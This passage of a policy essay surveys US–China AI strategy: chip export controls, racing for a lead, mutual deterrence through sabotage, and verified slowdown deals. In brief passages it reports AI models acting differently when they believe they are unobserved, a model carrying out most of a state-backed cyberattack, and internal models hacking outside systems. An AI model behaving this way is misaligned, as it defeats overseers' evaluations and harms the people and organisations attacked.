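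### Why chips are the main tool

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025 how the United States could keep its lead in AI. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), names energy, talent and computing power as the resources that decide who leads. China is strong in the first two. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. It lags meaningfully only in chips, so Chhabra calls access to chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in the contest.

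By his figures, the best American-designed AI chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers make perhaps a hundred times as many. Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export rules bar it from selling them to China.

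Chhabra thinks controls on chipmaking equipment will work for longer than controls on finished chips. A country can stockpile or smuggle chips, but it can't easily reproduce a full set of chipmaking machines. He wants American allies to match Washington's rules, extend them to all of China and stop supplying parts and repairs to Chinese factories. He also wants to stop Chinese firms from renting chips in foreign data centers or using American models through subsidiaries abroad. With access to American models, these firms can train smaller models to imitate them. This method, called distillation, makes up for some of the hardware the firms lack.

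As evidence that China feels the shortage, Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap". To show that the controls have slowed China's AI, he asks where the United States would be without them, but gives no estimate. His figures together imply that American designers' output of AI computing power is hundreds of times China's, yet Amodei puts Chinese models only six to twelve months behind, a modest lead for so large an advantage in hardware. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation may partly explain why the lead is not larger, and not all American-designed chips go to American laboratories. The shortage may also hurt China more as training runs grow.

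Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls, since they hold back some of its competitors. But it also gave up customers in September 2025, when it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever in the world they operate. Chhabra says this decision put national security ahead of near-term profit.

A lead in models also helps less if the rival can use them. That same month Anthropic caught a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, and judged that the group was working for the Chinese state. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. Chhabra cites the attack to show how much is at stake, but the attackers were using an American model. Aschenbrenner worried about theft, because he thought American laboratories were so easy to infiltrate that China could steal a finished model and use it to start improving AI on its own. Much of the lead would then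 be gone, although chip controls would still limit how many copies China could run.

The controls also depend on political will. Chhabra urged the administration, which had kept Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips from China, to withhold the slightly weaker H200 class as well. He warned that relaxing the rules could one day look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization now looks to him. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to treat AI as a security emergency, but it instead struck commercial deals and loosened export controls.

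### Would anyone spend the lead?

Aschenbrenner gives a six-month delay as an example of what safety might require. A country two years ahead could delay that long and still be a year and a half ahead, but he thinks a country two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". Amodei's estimate of the American lead falls between these. On that estimate, a six-month delay would use up at least half the lead and perhaps all of it.

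The lead is also divided among several companies, so a laboratory that slowed down might stay ahead of China and still lose its customers to another laboratory in California. Amodei recognizes this, writing that if one company doesn't build the technology, others will "nearly as fast". He wants a common legal framework to manage the race inside the democracies. The laws he praises, in California and New York, require large developers to be open about their safety practices, but not to slow down. Opinion in Washington has favored speed. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

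Even a government that controlled every American laboratory might hesitate to give up part of its lead. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because he thinks a few months' advantage could be decisive, and the same belief would make a president reluctant to give up six months. Intelligence agencies could not rule out that China was hiding a project or had just stolen a model. A two-year lead would reduce the fear, but the United States would have to gain it first, and building faster to widen the lead brings the dangerous period closer.

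Supporters can fairly reply that a lead allows caution that would be very hard in a close race. Companies do sometimes slow down. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but that was one company's decision and a small part of what Aschenbrenner had in mind. A government relying on the strategy would need to decide beforehand what would trigger a slowdown and who could order it. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner provides such a rule. Amodei would rather begin with transparency and tighten the law as evidence of danger grows.

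### Would China accept second place?

Both strategies end with China accepting terms from a stronger rival. Amodei expects its leaders to accept when they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Aschenbrenner expects them to see that they have lost and negotiate.

Aschenbrenner promises China's leaders noninterference, whereas Amodei wants democracies to use their AI to spread information that autocracies can't block. Amodei imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In the 2026 essay he raises the possibility that autocracy is simply unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Party leader who read this could reasonably conclude that accepting the bargain would eventually mean losing power.

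Aschenbrenner's offer sounds safer for the Party but is hard to believe. If superintelligence makes its owner unbeatable, nothing could hold the United States to a promise of noninterference after it had won, so Chinese leaders would have to trust a government that had just raced to gain that power over them.

China might attack before then. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, since each country would have only a short time to disable the other's computing clusters before it fell behind for good. He also notes that some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, by around 2027, which is when he expects human-level AI. He would offer the deal early enough to avoid a last-ditch attack, but China might refuse it if it still hoped to win. If the United States waited until the outcome was certain, China might already have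 attacked.

Historical precedents give the strategy only limited support. The Soviet Union gave up its contest with the West in 1991, but it still had nuclear weapons to protect it from conquest, and superintelligence is supposed to remove that protection. Aschenbrenner's other precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power and they agreed not to build bombs. China never agreed to go without the bomb, because it had tested its own in 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The precedent suggests that smaller countries might accept the coalition's offer, which would be useful, but it is little help in predicting how China, the most important rival, would respond.

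A coalition could also accept less than surrender by keeping its lead and using it to negotiate. Amodei came to support a verified slowdown later in 2026, and the analyst Chris McGuire favors pressuring China.

### Tegmark's charge of delusion

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the contest is a mistake because he expects human-level general AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race and, like Scher, argues that both sides lose if either one finishes.

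He argues that a Western race would almost certainly make China race too, and that both would then neglect safety. He accuses companies of training models not to say bad things when they need models without bad goals, and he challenges anyone who thinks the problem is under control to publish a plan. He says Amodei's "eternal 1991" would more likely be an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother.

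Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards for it, as governments already do for medicines and aircraft. More general systems would have to wait until their developers could give numerical guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines must show very low failure rates. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and later to press other countries to follow.

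Amodei accepts that AI could escape control but denies that this is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He thinks developers can reduce the risk by training a model's character, examining its internal workings and watching how it behaves in use. But some of his own evidence supports Tegmark. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested, and that a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 are a further reason to doubt that companies have the problem under control. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

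A stronger reply is that Chinese developers might continue even if the United States dropped out of the race, in which case dropping out would not avoid the danger. Tegmark says that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, but he doesn't show that American restraint would prevent it. Like MIRI's treaty, his proposal depends on both governments continuing to believe that general AI is uncontrollable, and each could approve its own models under its own standards.

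Even if Tegmark is right about control, his objection counts much more against building quickly than against keeping chips from China. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to do both. By January 2026 he wanted to use the chip controls to allow "a slight moderation" in the pace of development, as long as the democracies could still "comfortably beat the autocracies". Tegmark would require each side to prove that its system was safe before finishing it, however large its lead.

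## The case for mutual deterrence

Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect China to accept terms once it has clearly lost the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think it would act well before then. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they warned that "China would not sit idle" while the United States ran a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They believe that neither superpower would let the other gain a monopoly, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is their plan for turning this into a stable standoff.

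### How the threat would work

A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could gain the decisive military power that Aschenbrenner predicts, and one that lost control would put its enemies in as much danger as its own people. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise would reassure Russia, for example. So a state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would try to disable the project, and a government that expected this would not try to build superintelligence.

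A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why ordinary nuclear deterrence might not be enough. In the model, a country launches a nuclear first strike only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the upfront cost, D is the damage from nuclear war, and π is the probability of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. Almost no prize is large enough when retaliation is nearly certain. If D is a thousand times I, for example, a country with a 50% chance of success would need a prize worth about 1,000 times I, while a country with a 1% chance would need one worth about 99,000 times I.

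In the model's race to human-level general AI, no country can retaliate. A country that waits loses everything if its rival succeeds, and suffers the same disaster as its rival if the rival builds an AI that no one can control, so each country has a reason to go first. MAIM would add a penalty for going first, which rivals would have to impose before the project was finished. The model assumes that the first country to succeed would dominate completely, which many of MAIM's critics doubt.

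Hendrycks and colleagues describe the penalty as an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage of AI projects, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. They say that they are not advocating attacks and that states would make such threats anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the targets are vulnerable. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

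### What would keep it stable

Without preparation, states might lash out in panic or on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and tie their threats to concrete security interests. They also want AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways to verify where chips are. Some of this could begin without a treaty.

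Governments would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects too well, because a sudden effort to make them invulnerable could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that someone who wanted MAIM to work might put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They might also advise laboratories against the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and could stop it without missiles.

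That advice is hard to combine with the strategy's second part, nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, protect the weights of powerful models, and build in safeguards so that terrorists cannot use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. China and the United States share an interest in this. But laboratories would need security that stops terrorists while still letting a superpower's spies in. Aschenbrenner feared that Chinese spies would steal a finished model.

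The third part is competitiveness. States would keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and the United States would make more chips at home in case it lost access to Taiwan's. MAIM therefore lets rivals keep competing in AI and tries to prevent only a bid for monopoly, so each government must be able to tell from the outside whether the other is competing or seeking a monopoly.

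### Delaney's three claims

Delaney restates the argument as three claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
2. China will therefore sabotage American AI.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war.

He predicts that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because Chinese threats or attacks will stop it. He recommends that the two countries increase their capabilities slowly and safely together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. A person could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is a terrible way to manage the technology.

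Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25% for the prediction. These are one analyst's judgments. He also counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. This excludes the case where Washington believes the threat and holds back, so China never has to attack, which would be MAIM's greatest success. His 25% may therefore underestimate the chance that deterrence would work.

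For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. The same reasoning would apply if they swapped places. He also thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete.

### Does China expect to be disempowered?

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. This could happen if automated AI research quickly turned a small American lead into an enormous one, or if an American superintelligence escaped control.

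Nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could overpower China. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to protect China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would find hard to overcome. But MAIM depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and they might fear an attack that would never work.

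There is little evidence about Chinese views. Hendrycks and Khoja say that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones, but they cite no Chinese analyst. Mazarr found that most reports on official thinking suggest otherwise. Chinese experts did not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon, and they thought that spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney says that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If those people are wrong, an American breakthrough could surprise China before its leaders had made any threats.

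There is some evidence that Chinese strategists would see a company's breakthrough as a threat from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. But seeing a threat is much weaker than expecting defeat, and Delaney's 70% is mostly a forecast that China will become more worried as AI improves. Mazarr wrote before AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026, so his account may already be out of date.

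### Would China choose sabotage?

If the Chinese government did expect to lose its power, it would find any American reassurance as hard to believe as Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference. Patell and Guest add that a new American president might break a promise that the last one meant sincerely. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would restrict itself that much.

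Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, though. Chinese leaders may be unsure whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is close to getting one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. If so, Patell and Guest argue, modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war. China might also hope to catch up or steal the model, although Delaney notes that its shortage of chips could still hold it back.

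Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to end an American AI program. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In a RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms.

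Those judgments are mostly about war, and sabotage can stop far short of it. Delaney notes that governments already accept cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, so China might well try them. But the mildest attacks are the least likely to delay American AI by six months. His second claim therefore holds only if China is very good at cyberattacks or escalates to more severe attacks, which would give it much more to fear from retaliation.

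Data centers have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already fighting the United States, and the data centers were not on American soil, so China's conduct in its own past crises would be a better guide to whether it would strike first.

### Would Washington back down, and would China?

Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If the United States and China both survived as great powers, the United States could still get most of what it wanted. A president could also avoid admitting defeat by attributing the slowdown to American safety concerns.

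But a president might see compromise as weakness, or think that China was bluffing. Delaney mentions that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. A gradual series of attacks could show that China was serious this time. The United States might also try to continue in underground data centers or spread its training runs across many sites, though this would take time and money and could let China catch up.

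The third claim also depends on China's restraint. If China sabotaged American laboratories while hurrying to build its own superintelligence, the United States would probably escalate. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if China fears an uncontrolled superintelligence, but if it fears only an American one, it might prefer to slow the United States down and take the lead.

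American threats would then have to deter China. The analyst Jacob Stokes has written that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers, even before China develops human-level general AI. Under MAIM, China is supposed to see such a threat as defending the balance of power, but it could just as easily conclude that the United States wanted to keep a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash found that a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI is relatively more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly. If so, China might have reason to fear an American attack even if it had decided to accept the American lead.

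### Red lines and early strikes

Some of the first detailed criticism came from RAND within the same month. In the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of attack might not deter anyone. A country would lose its superintelligence project whether it gave the project up or was attacked, so it might as well continue and risk the attack.

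Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would be useful even against a country determined to continue. That country would have to spend money on protecting its data centers, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. They could have added that a country that stopped short of a bid for dominance would keep its data centers and its ordinary AI business, while one that suffered a serious attack could lose both.

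Mazarr also says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could disrupt frontier AI without destroying every target, because frontier AI depends on a few big facilities and a fragile supply chain. That may be enough to cause a delay, and they only need to show that a delay is possible. But if the developer kept its models and researchers, the attacker might have to strike again.

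A more serious disagreement is about when to attack. Rehman and colleagues see no obvious threshold. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and misperceptions could start a war. A government would have a reason to strike early, because if it waited too long, its rival might finish and be able to block any attack. A country that expected an early strike would have a reason to hurry or hide. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is also harder to observe than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

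Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion", which means AI research and development carried out by AI with full autonomy. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, objected that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if monitoring improved.

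The line is still blurry. If AI takes over the research gradually, there may be no particular day when human researchers stop mattering. Delaney warns that the United States could also make each training run only slightly larger than the last, so that China never has a clear moment to intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can deter without being precise. They note that American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and that this uncertainty restrains it. However, while everyone would notice a national blackout or a jet crossing a border, outsiders might not notice an AI system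 taking over the last tenth of a laboratory's research.

MAIM's proponents also say that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race itself, because governments that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider attacking it even if no one had proposed MAIM. This point is fair and supports their case for talking about red lines in advance. It is a weaker defense of keeping AI projects easy to attack, since an easy target makes a first strike more tempting.

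### Making AI harder to attack

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and say that MAIM doesn't need retaliation to work. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

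Mazarr would rather have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would protect, hide and spread out its data centers, prepare society for AI-enabled attacks, and stay near the frontier of AI so that it never became desperate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict through resilience without slowing American progress. Mueller had also worked on the RAND commentary.

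This approach depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come piecemeal, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others, so that no one gains total power in a single leap. The acceleration Amodei described in 2026 makes a slow transition less likely, although AI could advance quickly and still be uneven. If one country did make a sudden leap, its well-protected data centers would leave a frightened rival with fewer ways, short of a major attack, to stop it.

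### Treaty or war

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to cooperation. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, which MAIM would provide. At first, each country would rely on its own spies and saboteurs. Since spying is unreliable and sabotage is dangerous, both might later prefer inspections. They could then negotiate limits, knowing that either could disable a project that violated those limits. Hendrycks and colleagues hope this would lead to slow progress toward superintelligence under joint supervision. Delaney thinks such an arrangement could last only with good verification, because otherwise each side would feel pressure to break out of it first.

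Opponents of racing can also see merit in deterrence. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, keeps limited strikes as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favors deterrence over a race because deterrence would slow both countries down rather than speed them up. But the paper warns that better defenses could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless. States would then have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

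War could start in other ways. China might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or one of its cyberattacks might do more damage than intended, and the United States might retaliate. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

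Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on what else one fears. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to be worse than American dominance would not. Delaney also considers how much better or worse the future would be if the United States had to share it with China.

People who want the United States to stay ahead also borrow from MAIM, which gives them arguments for controlling chips, making more of them at home, and preparing to disable a Chinese project. But they have good reason to reject the vulnerability to sabotage that comes with it. Delaney's suggestions for those who want the United States to race include hardening data centers and credibly threatening severe retaliation for sabotage. If the United States did this while threatening Chinese data centers, it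 would look to Beijing very much like it was making the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

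## The case for slowing down only if China does too

Many of the people who build frontier AI would rather slow it through an agreement whose parties can all check on one another than through mutual deterrence, which relies on the threat of attack. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

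The signers see "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They want the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing "automated AI development". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that they did not define those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording. Both companies had stopped training new models after disclosing in July that some of their internal models had hacked outside systems, but they largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

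The signers acknowledge that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind, a situation Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a laboratory would keep going even with proof that its rival had stopped. The statement makes more sense if the laboratories would prefer to slow down together and only fear being the one that slows alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good verification can solve it. Much of the argument about China is over which of these games describes its government's choices.

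### What Amodei asks of China

In his earlier essays, Amodei wanted China to stay behind in AI. In January 2026, for example, he saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

By September Amodei also wanted to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that today's models are good enough to learn from. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, "to the extent this is possible". He warned that this coordination would be hard to verify.

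Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean stopping. In the November sequel he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he was willing to support a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement could last and preferred a mixture of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

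Amodei therefore asks China to slow its own frontier projects and let others check that it has. Meanwhile the United States would keep its lead and sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Since 2024 his views on how fast to build AI have changed much more than his views on China.

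According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also thinks that if China does not slow down, democracies can give up only as much time as they are ahead. In November he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are shorter than the six to twelve months by which Amodei thinks America leads, so under that limit the United States could start without China. The much longer slowdown that Lifland wants would need China's agreement.

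The essay *America First* considers whether the United States could set the pace of AI progress alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Distillation is one reason to take the idea seriously, because Chinese laboratories would have less to imitate if American models improved more slowly. But they could still catch up, and the United States would then have to speed up again or make a deal.

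The effect of a joint slowdown on the American lead depends on its design. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs sixteen months to close it. If both countries instead accept the same ceiling on capability, China reaches the ceiling a little after the United States and the lead disappears. Amodei's promise to preserve the American lead fits a shared reduction in speed, but China has an obvious reason to prefer a shared ceiling.

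### McGuire's maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and before that he worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 presidential summit, he argues that China is not yet willing to make a serious agreement. He says its leaders care most about catching up, think they can close an eight-month gap, and treat safety talks as a way to get American technology.

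He sees three ways to change this:

1. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that China then kept its promises.
2. It could tighten the controls to widen its lead, a policy he calls "maximum pressure".
3. It could keep its present policy and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten China's leaders.

The third option has a precedent. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance in nuclear talks before the Cuban missile crisis, but within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire still chooses maximum pressure, because he does not want to depend on a disaster or on China's goodwill.

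McGuire thinks closing the loopholes in the controls could widen the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China's leaders would then see American AI as a profound threat and accept limits on their own AI in exchange for even modest limits on America's. He expects them to comply because the United States, with its better models, could catch them cheating and punish them.

The longer lead would be useful even if China never signed an agreement. A country eighteen months ahead could take most of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. But McGuire's range is a forecast. He thinks China has stayed so close despite its shortage of chips because of the loopholes, and we can only find out whether he is right by closing them.

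He also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not get the controls eased by agreeing to safety rules. Washington would instead offer to restrain its own AI development. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, this relies on a government limiting itself while it is well ahead, which would be hard to defend to voters who had heard for years that the lead kept them safe.

### Trading throttling for pacing

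Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to win a deal that slows both countries.

Like McGuire, Goldstein and Salib want to use American strength. McGuire would apply the pressure first and refuse to negotiate over it, whereas Goldstein and Salib would give it up in exchange for pacing. A threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would remove it. Washington has been restricting chip sales since 2022, so it would have to convince Beijing either that it would otherwise impose much harsher measures or that it would really lift some of the existing controls.

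If they are right, Amodei's terms are unlikely to succeed as they stand, because he wants to keep both the lead and the controls. He might avoid this problem with a deal that expired after a few years, or one with a ceiling that both countries would eventually reach, since neither deal would keep China in second place permanently. An American president would then have to defend an agreement that let China catch up, if only to a level that both governments considered safe.

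### One laboratory for both countries

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier suggested a shared lab, so that neither country would come second. They argue that disarmament suits nuclear weapons better than AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines, scientific discoveries and wealth.

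AI has a different advantage because anyone can copy software at almost no cost. If the leading country shared its best model, its rival would catch up at once and neither would have a reason to race. But either country could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into what they jokingly call "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into it and hire the best researchers, so that no secret project could keep up.

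The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies. Goldstein and Salib think the laboratory could proceed carefully, since neither government would fear falling behind the other.

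The equal division would require the United States to give up its greatest advantage and reverse its export controls. McGuire would regard it as an extreme form of his first option. The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every private company and possible secret project, which could push it to hurry. To slow down safely, it would need the two governments to restrain everyone else and check that they had done so, and a conditional slowdown already has this problem.

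AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a smaller form of sharing, which is to allow exports of chips whose quality is pegged to that of China's own chips. The United States would aim for a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one. This would leave China in second place, but with a steady supply of chips that it could lose by breaking an agreement.

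### Does pressure make Beijing bargain?

McGuire says Chinese officials and companies have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI, so they should value relief from those controls. But their complaints show only that they want the chips, and they could still refuse any limit on how they use them.

It is unclear whether the Chinese government wants advanced American chips. In December 2025, after the Trump administration agreed to let China buy more advanced chips, *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argued that China did not want them. Yet AI Frontiers notes that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips. The two reports are consistent if companies want the best chips they can get now while officials want them to buy Chinese ones. In that case, a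 threat to cut off supplies would worry the companies more than the leaders who would have to sign an agreement, and it would help officials who argue that China must make its own chips.

Building that supply takes time. In January Amodei thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period for AI to fall within those years. If he is right about both, American pressure could have most of its effect before China replaces American chips. If superintelligence takes much longer, the controls may have lost their force by the time the United States most needs a deal.

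Pressure also affects how China hears the offer. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports, and the foreign ministry dismissed such warnings as "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. That description is accurate, whether or not the policy is a good one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

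These were quick public reactions to one executive's essay, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept in private. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute the official response to geopolitics and think it could change if Chinese companies began to see catastrophic risks in their own models. That change would not require American pressure.

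McGuire's own evidence about how Chinese strategists think gives a reason to doubt his proposal. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in arms control. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a similar view from a conversation in Beijing about the long effort by Washington and Moscow to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The writer's Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." People who draw this lesson would probably be most reluctant to sign an agreement when they were furthest behind, which is when McGuire expects them to give in.

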